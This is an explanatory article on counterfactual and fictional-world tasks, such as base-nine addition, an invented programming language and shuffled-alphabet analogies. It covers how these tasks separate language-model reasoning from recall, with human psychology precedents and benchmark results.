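# Counterfactual and fictional-world tasks as tests of scientific reasoning without recall

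## Why test science with facts that no model can have memorised

A fictional-world task is a test question whose facts or rules someone has changed or made up, so that the answer cannot come from memory. Researchers use such tasks to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from an enormous body of text, including textbooks, journal articles, encyclopedias and worked exam solutions. When a model answers a science question correctly, it may have worked out the answer or reproduced something it stored during training. Fictional-world tasks are an attempt to find out which. Psychologists were giving people tasks of this kind by the 1970s.

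Suppose that the Earth circled the Sun at twice its present distance. How long would a year last? The answer is about 2.8 of our years, and there are at least three ways to reach it. A model may have met this exercise, which is a common one, and repeat the number. It may remember Kepler's third law, under which the square of a planet's orbital period grows with the cube of its distance from the Sun, and take the square root of 2³. Or it may start from Newton's law of gravitation. On a circular orbit the Sun's pull supplies exactly the force that bends the planet's path, so

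GMm/r² = 4π²mr/T²

where G is the gravitational constant, M and m are the masses of the Sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and T is the orbital period. Solving for T gives T² = 4π²r³/GM. Doubling r multiplies T by √8, or about 2.83.

All three get the same mark from an answer key. Asking for written working is of limited help, because textbooks print this derivation too, and a model can recall it line by line. How a model reached its answer matters to someone who uses the score to predict how it will do on a question that nobody has answered yet, though not to someone who only wants to know the length of the year. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on whether benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure what their makers intend, makes the general point that for many abilities the route to an answer is as important as its correctness.

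### Recall and contamination

Recall is producing an answer, formula or fact stored during training rather than deriving it from the material given. Contamination, a narrower term, is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. A survey, *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), separates exact contamination, where the training data contain the test item itself, from syntactic contamination, where they contain a reworded copy. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts translations and discussions of the item. Test questions get into training data when developers scrape the web and collect benchmark files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through the problems. Some developers also add test questions deliberately to raise their models' leaderboard rankings.

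*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites earlier work in which nearly all major models showed significant contamination, with rates as high as 91.8%. New benchmarks soon become contaminated too, because people copy them into repositories, forums and derived datasets. Even a benchmark with restricted access can leak indirectly, for instance when one model is trained on another's outputs.

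Writing new questions and keeping them secret prevents contamination, at least for a while, but a model can still answer them by recalling a formula. A question about the orbital period of Mars at 1.7 times its present distance from the Sun may appear nowhere in the training data, yet Kepler's third law answers it in one line. A test of scientific knowledge should reward this kind of recall, since working scientists rely on it too. But a test of derivation has to make the remembered formula useless, so the tester must change the facts and not just the wording.

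### Three ways to block recall

The mildest alteration is a renamed task, which keeps a real structure but replaces its names with invented ones. For example, a model might be told that the planet Vash circles the star Orrin and asked to calculate the length of the planet's year from the figures supplied. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) did this to 100 Wikipedia passages, including one on the Apollo programme, replacing people, places, dates and quantities with fictitious ones while preserving the logic of the text. Renaming prevents a model from relying on what it has memorised about a particular planet or space programme, but the model can still use general laws it has memorised. If it recognises that Vash is in orbit, it can apply Kepler's laws.

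In a counterfactual task, the tester changes a familiar rule, law or constant so that a model relying on memory gets the wrong answer. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the same derivation would give T² proportional to r⁴, so doubling the distance would make the year four times as long. A model that uses Kepler's law will answer 2.8 times.

An invented-system task goes further and asks about a system generated from scratch, so the model cannot have memorised facts specific to it. *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that generates artificial organisms with genes labelled G001, G002 and so on. The model has to find out what the genes do by suppressing or boosting them, within an observation budget that limits how many experiments it may run.

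### Conflict with memory and absence of memory

A changed rule and an invented system both prevent a model from answering by recall, but they make different demands on it. Under a changed rule, the model's memory conflicts with the evidence, so it must suppress the remembered answer as well as find the right one. It must also discard only what the change affects. In the inverse-cube world, it must drop the old exponent but keep Newton's second law, the geometry of circles and ordinary algebra. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) isolates this demand in a small artificial setting. Each question requires the model to chain two relations between entities. The premise replaces one relation, and the model must recall the other from training.

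With an invented system, the model has no known answer to suppress, and the difficulty is inferring a rule from observations. In counterfactual tasks, the tester usually states the new rule, but the rules of an invented system are often hidden, so the model must discover them before it can apply them. A model could apply an inverse-cube law of gravity without error when told of it, yet be unable to infer that law from a table of planetary positions. Another model could be good at finding patterns in new data but revert to the inverse-square law whenever a question mentions the Sun.

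The two designs also yield different evidence. A counterfactual task has a default version, the familiar form of the same task, so testers can measure the difference in scores. If a model gets 90% of orbit questions right under real gravity and 60% under the inverse-cube law, its score drops by 30 percentage points. The drop alone does not identify the cause, which could be interference from the stored law, an unpractised derivation or a misunderstanding of the new rule. Wrong answers give some further evidence, since an answer of 2.8 suggests that the model used Kepler's law, and 3.4 suggests a different error, perhaps in the algebra. An invented system usually has no default version, so testers need another basis for comparison. Gogleva and colleagues, for example, compared their language models with three conventional programs, one of which runs no experiments and always makes the same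 prediction.

Renamed tasks fall between conflict and absence, depending on how thorough the renaming is. A passage in which every name is fictitious has little to conflict with, but one that keeps the Apollo programme's name and changes the year its crew landed contradicts what the model has stored. The difference seems to matter in practice, since Tighidet and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they replaced up to about half of the names and numbers, then partly recovered towards full replacement.

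### The interest from hazard assessment

Much of the demand for tests of reasoning without recall comes from people who assess whether AI systems are dangerous. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes dangerous capability evaluations as checks on whether a system is approaching a level of ability that would make severe harm possible. Assessors can hardly ask a model to help with a real attack, so they rely on proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous work.

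Some of these proxies measure knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for instance, tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and researchers have used it to evaluate methods meant to remove such knowledge from a model. One of those methods lowered scores on the benchmark while largely preserving the model's general abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that a lower score does not show that the hazardous capability has been completely or robustly removed.

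Hazardous research requires both facts and skill in using them. Even if a model forgot the facts completely, it would keep the skill, and it could regain the facts if a user pasted in a few papers or it found them with a search tool. A model that reasons well could therefore become dangerous despite a reassuringly low score on a knowledge test. A fictional-world task bears directly on this risk because it measures what a model can do with facts it has only just been given. The argument is strongest where the missing facts are written down somewhere, and weaker where they are unpublished results or practical laboratory know-how, which a user may be unable to supply.

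Knowledge tests can also cause undue alarm by making a model look more capable than it is. The same review notes that contamination inflates apparent capability when test items resemble the training data, so a high score may come from a model that has read widely but could not reason beyond what it has read without help.

The other advantage of fictional tasks is that researchers can publish them. A good test built on real pathogens is partly an information hazard, meaning that its spread could help someone do harm, because the questions show what matters and the answer key shows how to do it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological capabilities, is designed to test abilities that could empower an attacker while minimising such hazards. An answer key about an organism that does not exist gives an attacker very little. Gogleva and colleagues released the code of their world openly, and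 a follow-up study in the same world, *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), also used only synthetic systems generated by code. The test remains usable after publication because a random seed, a difficulty level and a number of genes fully determine each organism, so a new seed gives a new organism that no training data can contain. The drawback is that fictional tasks differ from real ones, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that performance on safe proxy tasks does not always predict performance on the tasks they stand in for.

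### Human precedents

Psychologists studying scientific reasoning had the same trouble with prior knowledge, and they also invented worlds to get around it. In 1960 Peter Wason asked people to discover a rule governing triples of numbers, after telling them that 2-4-6 obeyed it. About 80% guessed wrong the first time, mostly after testing only triples that fitted their hypothesis. Because critics found the task artificial, Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney (1977) built a simulated research environment on a computer screen. *Assessing impact of instruction treatments on positive test selection in hypothesis testing* (Carruth, 2008) describes this environment in detail.

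Participants fired particles across a screen that held triangles, squares and discs, some at full brightness and some at half. Certain objects stopped the particles, and participants had to work out which. An invisible barrier surrounded every half-bright object, whatever its shape. But the experimenters had arranged the first two screens to suggest that triangles were responsible, and half of the participants formed that hypothesis. The experimenters then told each of these 20 people to test, confirm or disconfirm their hypothesis, and had them choose between pairs of further experiments. About 70% of the choices were experiments that the experimenters classed as confirming, and the instructions made no significant difference.

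The researchers took this as a bias towards confirmation. Carruth describes a later, more charitable reading by the psychologist Joshua Klayman, in which people look where they expect the effect because that is often a good way to find out that they are wrong. Someone who thinks triangles stop the particle, for example, will see it pass through when they fire at a fully bright triangle. In a larger version of the environment from 1978, the few participants who readily gave up refuted hypotheses ended up further from the laws of the artificial universe than when they started. In *When Falsification Fails*, Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt later found that science students told to consider several hypotheses at once and try to falsify them did significantly worse than students without such instructions.

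Klahr and Dunbar's *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988) used a toy robot tank called BigTrak. Twenty undergraduates first learned to program the tank with keys such as "forward" and "fire", each followed by a number. The experimenter then pointed to a key marked RPT, told them that it meant "repeat" and took a number, and asked them to find out how it worked. Nineteen succeeded, taking an average of 19.8 minutes and about 18 programs. The key made the tank repeat the previous N instructions once, where N was the number entered. Dunbar and Klahr's companion report, *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes* (1988), also describes the experiments.

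Nobody began with the correct idea. Seventeen of the 20 assumed that the number counted repetitions, apparently by analogy with the keys they already knew, so they drew on memory even though none of them had seen the device before. Thirteen corrected their first idea by experimenting until they got a revealing result. The other seven saw that their results ruled out every version of their first idea and searched their memories for another. Memory could also help. When Klahr and Dunbar asked ten more adults to list possible explanations before touching the key, five named the correct one without any evidence. Children found the problem far harder. Of 22 aged roughly eight to eleven, all with some programming instruction, two discovered the rule, but 14 said they were certain they had.

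Dunbar later set up a conflict with prior belief deliberately. In a 1993 experiment that Garavan and colleagues describe, he first taught 20 people material that led them to expect genes to switch other genes on, then gave them a simulated system in which the controlling genes worked by inhibition. Thirteen still believed in activation at the end. They had seen the contrary results but stretched the activation hypothesis to fit them. Those who found the inhibitory mechanism had made explaining the odd results their new goal.

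## Familiar tasks under changed rules: the eleven-task study of 2023

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested whether prior beliefs influence language models, as Dunbar had found they influence people. They took eleven familiar tasks, changed a rule in each, and gave the models both versions. A model with a general method for a task should do about as well under both rules, while a model that has learned only the usual case should do worse under the new one.

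Wu and colleagues described a task as a function f that turns an input x into an answer within a "world" w, the set of conditions that the answer must respect. For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the number base. An ordinary test varies x and leaves w alone, so contamination can spoil it. Wu and colleagues kept the task and varied w. Their default world is the one used in most written examples of the task, such as base ten for arithmetic. The changed worlds only had to be less common than the default, not entirely new.

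### One sum in base nine

In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89, with no carrying. Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. In the units column, 7 + 2 makes one group of nine with nothing left over, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 makes nine again, so we write 0 and carry 1. That last 1 goes in the third place, and the answer is 100.

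We can confirm this by converting to base ten, where 27 becomes 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 becomes 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. They add up to 81, which is 9², written as 100 in base nine.

A model that adds in base ten as usual will answer 89, which is not a base-nine number because it contains a 9. A model that converts the numbers to base ten but doesn't convert the sum back will answer 81. Wu and colleagues used only sums whose answers differ between the two bases, so a model that always added in base ten would get every one wrong.

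### The comprehension check

A model might also fail because it did not understand the new rule. To test for this, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check to almost every task, a much simpler question whose answer also depends on the rule. For addition, they asked which number comes next. In base nine, 20 comes after 18, so a model that answers 19 is still counting in base ten.

The programming task used ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that it counts positions in a list or a piece of text from one instead of zero. The check was to give the output of short expressions such as "qrstu"[4], which is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy.

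A model that passes the check but fails the task probably didn't misunderstand the rule. GPT-4 passed 90% of the base-nine checks. Claude 1.3 passed fewer than half, so its near-zero score on base-nine addition is weaker evidence of how well it can add. The check also measures more than understanding, because a model must run a little code to answer the ThonPy questions.

### The scores

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. They stated the rule in the prompt and gave no worked examples. On most tasks each model answered twice, once directly and once after the phrase "Let's think step by step", which prompts a model to write out its working.

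The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent, first on the default version of each task and then on the changed version. Where Wu and colleagues tried several changes of very different difficulty, the table shows only one. The last column gives accuracy on the comprehension check under the changed rule, using the result with step-by-step prompting where they tested both with and without it.

| Task | Changed rule | Direct answer | Step by step | Check |
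|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base nine | 100.0 → 23.4 | 98.2 → 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Counting from one | 58.4 → 18.6 | 73.5 → 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing a program | Counting from one | 82.5 → 40.5 | not tested | – |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Five other word orders | 88.0 → 63.0–68.0 | 76.0 → 66.0–70.0 | 95.0–100.0 |
| Logical deduction | Premises that defy common sense | 93.8 → 74.1 | 98.8 → 82.7 | 97.4 |
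| Placing objects in a room | Compass turned 180° | 79.0 → 6.0 | 98.0 → 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Drawing an object with code | Upside down | 82.0 → 57.0 | 86.0 → 51.0 | 99.0 |
| Guitar chords | Two strings retuned | 47.5 → 1.7 | 42.5 → 10.0 | 100.0 |
| Notes of famous tunes | Keys other than C major | 48.2 → 20.4 | 64.3 → 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Legality of chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 73.8 → 50.0 | 87.8 → 53.6 | 100.0 |
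| SET card game | Number rule inverted | 100.0 → 21.0 | 100.0 → 61.0 | 96.0 |

In SET, a player looks for three cards that are all alike or all different in each of colour, shape, shading and number. The changed version required exactly two of the three cards to match in number.

When GPT-4 answered directly, its addition score fell from 100.0% in base ten to 23.4% in base nine, a drop of 76.6 percentage points. When it worked step by step, the score fell from 98.2% to 38.6%, a drop of 59.6 points.

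The size of the drop does not reliably show how well a model performs under the changed rule. Step-by-step working raised GPT-4's ThonPy score from 18.6% to 24.8%, but it raised the Python score by more, so the drop grew from 39.8 to 48.7 points. In base eight, step-by-step working lowered the share of sums GPT-4 got right from 82.3% to 60.2%.

### Partial ability

GPT-4 scored 39% on base-nine addition, far more than guessing would give. It would have scored close to zero if it had only stored the answers to base-ten sums, and about as well as in base ten if it had a fully general method of adding. It therefore seems to have had some general ability and also to have relied on procedures that worked only in base ten. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist, as points on a continuum.

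Results on longer sums support this reading. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in base ten and from 39% to 15% in base nine. Accuracy fell in both bases, which suggests that GPT-4 uses some of the same procedure for both, but it fell much less in base ten, as one would expect if memory was helping there.

The tasks have to be considered separately because the score for guessing differs between them. Half of the chess openings were legal only under the normal rules and half only under the changed ones, so random guessing scores 50% and a player who ignores the change scores zero. GPT-4's 53.6% is therefore almost no evidence that it could judge openings under the changed rules, although it was not simply applying the normal ones. In the room task, random placement would score about 17%. GPT-4 scored only 9% with the compass turned around, which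 is consistent with it still putting north in its usual place.

Some of the success under changed rules may also come from memory. GPT-4 did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in bases nine and eleven, which are closer to ten but rare. Among the guitar tunings, it did best with drop-D, which many guitarists use.

Word association can also produce the right answer under a false premise. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) gave models passages with premises such as "If cats were vegetarians" and compared the probabilities of two endings, in this case that families fed their cats fish or cabbages. GPT-3 assigned a higher probability to the ending that fitted the premise in 71% of a large set of passages, and RoBERTa, an older model, did so in 61%. The researchers then inserted "In reality" before the last sentence, which makes fish the right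 answer again. GPT-3 still favoured the cabbages type of ending in 28% of passages and RoBERTa in 57%, so RoBERTa was mostly responding to nearby words such as "vegetarians".

After GPT-4 saw sixteen sums worked out in base nine, its score in that base rose to 88.4%, and the gap with base ten shrank from 59.6 points to 11.5. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that further examples were helping less and less. Still, the examples removed about four-fifths of the gap without any retraining, so much of it must have reflected how GPT-4 approached unfamiliar sums unaided, rather than a fixed limit on what it could do.

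### Translating the task back

Wu and colleagues cautioned that a drop in performance could overstate or understate a model's reliance on memory. It may overstate it if the changed task is harder. Base eleven has an extra digit to handle, and sums in base nine are longer on average. A musician asked for the fourth note of a tune in an unusual key might recall it in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. In a later dispute about letter puzzles, researchers disagreed over whether such extra work explains the drops and whether it also affects people.

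The drop may also understate reliance on memory, because a model can sometimes translate the changed task back into the familiar one. If a model has memorised a logic puzzle about dogs, and the tester replaces "dogs" with "headphones" to make the premises absurd, the model can swap the word back and recall the solution instead of working it out. Wu and colleagues found no good way to forbid this, and they suggest it may explain the generally high scores on the logic task. In the drawing task, they did forbid the obvious shortcut of using a command to rotate the finished picture.

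The 2023 study treated number bases and ThonPy as less open to being solved by converting back to the familiar version, because those changes affect how the task works. In ThonPy, subtracting one from every index fails when a program uses a dictionary, whose keys do not shift. But addition in another base can be done by converting to base ten. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), which reuses addition in bases eight and sixteen, includes conversion to base ten and back among the task's steps. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints responses in which models add 66 and 50 in base seven. Some of the working converts the numbers to 48 and 35, adds them to get 83, and converts that to 146. Other working carries directly in base seven and reaches the same answer.

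Converting the numbers to base ten is real reasoning, since it requires an understanding of place value. But a model that does this is still adding in base ten. If its accuracy drops only slightly, it has shown that it can turn a new problem into one it knows how to solve, which is useful in science, but not that its method of addition is independent of the base.

### Reasoning-trained models

All the scores in the table come from models released by mid-2023. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and these models do much better when the rule change is short and clearly stated.

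*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested this with computer programs. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect when the question stated a change and they only had to follow the program forward, but they scored below half when they first had to work out a hidden value from what the program had actually done. For example, if a program adds an unknown number to its input and printed 7 when given 5, the model must infer that the number is 2 before it can answer that the program would have printed 10 for 8. These questions are easier than ThonPy in one respect, because they change a value inside a program rather than the rules of the language.

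Small reasoning models can do some unfamiliar arithmetic. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters failed to solve 6% of three-digit base-seven multiplications and 74% of four-digit ones. The small models in that study solved every base-ten addition.

Other studies also found large drops. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for correct answers. On questions whose premises contradicted what the models had learned, the larger model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the smaller model's from 64.2% to 36.0%. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gave open models the full formal rules of a programming language and asked them to find violations. The models did especially badly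 when the researchers swapped the language's keywords, so that familiar words had different meanings.

Stronger models can fail when the change is disguised. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) made small alterations to competition mathematics problems and to famous puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. OpenAI's o3 and the open model Qwen3-32B fell back on the well-known solution. In some cases they had first understood the altered condition correctly, so a comprehension check would not have predicted the failure. However, the problems were meant to resemble famous ones as closely as possible, so the results show the influence of memory at its strongest.

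The largest recent gap comes from *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), in which models solved all 80 programming problems in mainstream languages but at best 11.2% of them in five obscure ones. Worked examples added only 0.8 points, whereas they helped GPT-4 more with base-nine sums. But these are real languages that are notoriously awkward to write as well as rare in the training data. An experienced programmer would also do far worse in Brainfuck than in Python, so the 89-point gap reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

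These studies use different tasks from Wu and colleagues, so there is no single figure for how far the drops have shrunk. The drops appear to have mostly disappeared for strong reasoning models following a short, explicit change. Small models can still lose around 30 points, and stronger ones make mistakes when a problem looks like a familiar one. Models released since o3 and o4-mini may well do better on these tests.

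### Tracing the consequences of a false premise

Arithmetic under a changed rule has one correct result, but many scientific what-if questions have more than one defensible outcome because a single change spreads through several systems. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced WhatIfBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can trace these consequences. The question states the premise, so the model does not have to discover a hidden law.

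The benchmark has 220 questions, of which 113 are on science and technology, 79 are on history and society, and 28 combine the two. Wang and colleagues collected 611 candidates from sites such as *xkcd What If* and Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, and kept 36% of them. Models answer in ordinary prose.

Another model, GPT-5.4, then turns each answer into a causal graph. It splits the text into claims and links them with arrows labelled with relations such as cause, condition or contrast. For example, if an answer says that without a Moon the Earth's tides would weaken and shore life would therefore change, the graph would have an arrow from the first claim to the second. GPT-5.4 then checks whether the answer explicitly supports each causal arrow, including its direction. The process score is the percentage of causal arrows that pass, so an answer with 14 of 20 passing scores 70.

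GPT-5.4 also marks the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as keeping to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and respecting scientific constraints. These marks, converted to percentages, give the rubric score. The final score is the average of the two.

| Model | Final score, all questions | Process score, science | Rubric score, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 64.0 |
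| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 69.1 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 56.3 | 68.4 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 | 64.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 64.9 | 48.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 57.7 | 52.2 |

Wang and colleagues sorted the faults in answers that scored below 60 into five overlapping types. The most common for every model was the causal gap, an unsupported link or missing step between premise and consequence. It appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek's. Answers also broke off a long chain of effects, left out the mechanism or missed what the question's criteria required. Premise drift, in which the answer departs from the stated premise, is the fault most similar to answering 89 in base nine. It affected 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and between 30% and 39% of the other models'. These percentages exclude answers that scored 60 or more, so they do not measure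 how often a model drifts overall.

The process score measures coherence, not scientific truth, so an answer that clearly explains a false mechanism can get full marks on it. Only the rubric offers some protection against bad physics. The absolute scores are hard to interpret because the judge, GPT-5.4, is instructed to reject any link the text doesn't plainly support, and a rejected link may be an error in drawing the graph. Human auditors found 89% to 92% of the extracted links valid. The ranking is more reliable, since Claude Sonnet 5 put the six models in the same order when it replaced GPT-5.4 as judge.

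WhatIfBench has no default versions of its tasks, so it cannot measure how much a model's score drops when the premise is changed. GPT-5.5 may lose marks because the premise is false, or because long causal explanations are hard to write even about the real world. Wang and colleagues also tested the six models on IfQA, a set of questions with counterfactual premises and short, fixed answers, and the models scored between 90% and 93%. This suggests that the long explanation is the main difficulty, though IfQA dates from 2023 and the models may have seen some of its questions in training.

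## Letter puzzles in a shuffled alphabet: two explanations of one drop

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees a b c d change to a b c e and must change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in the 1980s to study analogy with almost no factual knowledge involved. More recently, researchers have disagreed about why a language model's score drops when the alphabet is shuffled. Some take the drop as a sign that the model never had the abstract rule. Others think the model has the rule but cannot carry out the extra work that an unfamiliar alphabet requires.

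### GPT-3 and the undergraduates

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave four kinds of analogy to GPT-3 and to undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. Fifty-seven of the students did the letter-string puzzles, which used six transformations: adding the next letter, moving the last letter forwards in the alphabet, moving the first letter backwards in the alphabet, removing a repeated letter, correcting a misplaced letter, and sorting the letters.

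Without any worked examples, GPT-3 had 1.76 times the students' odds of answering correctly, so it would solve about 64% of puzzles that half the students solved. Both did worse when the new string differed in more ways from the old one, for example by being reversed or having each letter doubled. The same kinds of puzzle also tended to be hard for both. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without direct training.

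Strictly speaking, a letter-string puzzle has no single right answer. Someone who answers i j k e has followed a consistent rule: replace the last letter with e. Webb and colleagues counted only the more abstract answer as correct, and their critics did the same.

### Two reruns with strange alphabets

Webb and colleagues had acknowledged to the journal's reviewers that web pages discuss letter-string puzzles, so GPT-3's training data might have included similar ones. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) therefore shuffled the alphabet and stated the new order with each puzzle. They also doubled the interval, so the last letter, for example, moved forward two places instead of one.

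With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six transformations. It kept roughly its earlier accuracy only when removing a repeated letter and when sorting, two tasks whose answers use only letters already in the puzzle. The 121 University of Washington undergraduates who took the same test did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet, although the GPT-3 study's first author had expected people to find the new puzzles much harder too.

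Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They made 28 alphabets in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had moved, and two in which symbols replaced the letters. They also borrowed the idea of a comprehension check from Wu and colleagues. They recruited 136 people online and gave each of them 14 puzzles. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy stayed fairly level from one alphabet to the next. The models' accuracy fell when letters moved and fell sharply again with symbols. Some of the models' wrong answers came from using the ordinary alphabet instead of the one supplied.

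The gap between people and GPT-4 narrowed on harder puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell's longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), had 263 participants and added puzzles in which the new string also differed in kind from the old one. With one such difference, people got 36% right and GPT-4 27%. With three, people got 26% and GPT-4 20%, and changing the alphabet made little further difference to either. Scores this low have little room to fall, so only the simple puzzles are much use for measuring a drop.

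### One puzzle in two alphabets

Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet has all 26 letters in a random order, with "b f z t n j" near the start and "p d i c s e" at the end. In an example that uses this alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell ask what p d i c changes to if b f z t changes to b f z n. The table shows the solutions to this puzzle and the ordinary one side by side.

| Step | a b c d → a b c e; i j k l → ? | b f z t → b f z n; p d i c → ? |
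|---|---|---|
| Find the change | d has become e | t has become n |
| Identify the relation | e comes after d, known by heart | Find t and n in the list; n is one place after t |
| Find the matching letter | l | c |
| Apply the relation | m comes after l, known by heart | Find c in the list and move one place, to s |
| Answer | i j k m | p d i s |

Both columns use the same abstract rule, which is to replace the last letter with the one that follows it. In the shuffled version, the solver must also search a list three times, judge a distance and take a step along the list, all while ignoring the ordinary alphabet, where d follows c. Someone who falls back on that order will answer p d i d. When the rule moves a letter by two places, the solver has to count rather than just spot a neighbour.

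### A version of GPT-4 that could run code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that this extra work explains the drop. They argued that language models are known to count badly, so a model that reasons well by analogy could still fail on a shuffled alphabet. GPT-4 got 21.7% of puzzles right on Hodel and West's alphabet. When Webb and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, it did about as well as people. The human scores came from 99 people who did puzzles with an interval of one place and another 97 who did puzzles with an interval of two.

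Without being told to, the model used code to look up the position of each letter, and then worked out the rule from the positions. When Webb and colleagues told the same version not to run code, its score fell to 22.5%, almost exactly that of ordinary GPT-4, so the improvement came from the code and not from some other difference between the two versions. Working step by step without code also helped GPT-4, but left it well below the human level.

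In a 2024 preprint of the reply, the version with code solved 70 of 120 puzzles. When the puzzle was to add the next letter, it got all ten right with an interval of one place, but nine out of ten wrong with an interval of two. In those nine, it had assumed the interval was one instead of using code to measure it. This is good evidence for the counting explanation, because the model failed where it skipped the count. Hodel and West's puzzles had been online before this GPT-4's training data ended, so Webb and colleagues made a new shuffled alphabet to check for contamination, and the model did equally well on it.

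Other results fit the counting explanation less well. The version with code failed all 20 puzzles that required correcting a letter out of place and 14 of the 20 that required sorting. In many of these failures, it used a different but defensible rule. For example, when the source string had been sorted by swapping its second and fourth letters, a solver could swap the letters in those positions in the new string instead of sorting it. About 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study were also of this kind. Some of the failures therefore reflect the marking scheme and the fact that a single example often fits several rules.

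### Separating the rule from its execution

Lewis and Mitchell rejected the counting explanation. They pointed out that solving the puzzle about p d i c requires only understanding what "next" means in the alphabet supplied, not knowing that p is the 21st letter, and that the new alphabets were there to test that understanding. They also noted that the code turns the letters into a number sequence, a familiar kind of problem. The same difficulty arose when models converted base-nine sums to base ten. Webb and colleagues answered that people also solve strange problems by recasting them as familiar ones, and that analogy largely consists of doing so.

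Two simpler tests show more precisely where GPT-4 went wrong. As a comprehension check, Lewis and Mitchell asked the models which letter came before or after a given one. GPT-4 was right at least 97% of the time on average, even for letters that had moved. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the interval between two given letters, it was right only 10.8% of the time. GPT-4 could apparently apply a relation it was given, such as finding the letter after t, but could not reliably identify one, such as n being one place after t.

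Webb and colleagues attribute that failure to poor counting, which they treat as separate from analogy. Lewis and Mitchell count recognising the relation in a new alphabet as part of reasoning by analogy. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which steps the word "reasoning" should cover, and more test scores will not settle that. The experiment with code shows that GPT-4 could use the abstract rule in simple successor puzzles once it had the letters' positions, but not that it could solve them robustly on its own.

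Lewis and Mitchell's results on digit matrices, another kind of analogy, are harder to attribute to counting. In these puzzles, the solver fills the blank, usually at the bottom right, in a three-by-three grid of numbers that follows a pattern. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 had correctly located the blank in all nine trials of a comprehension check. But it still scored 79% when they replaced the digits with symbols and left out patterns that depended on numerical order. This suggests that its difficulty with symbol alphabets came from having to use an unfamiliar order rather than from the unfamiliar symbols alone.

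The best way to tell whether a solver lacks the rule or fails to carry it out is to test the individual steps and the whole puzzle in the same alphabets. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* They gave short letter-string puzzles to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine at a Dutch school, and four models, each run about 62 times. The puzzles used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols. The table gives the percentage correct.

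| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models directly which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, so an inability to step along the list cannot explain why its score on the analogies fell by 22 points from Latin to symbols. Llama 3.1 did badly with symbols on both tasks, so that inability may account for much of its 52-point drop on the analogies.

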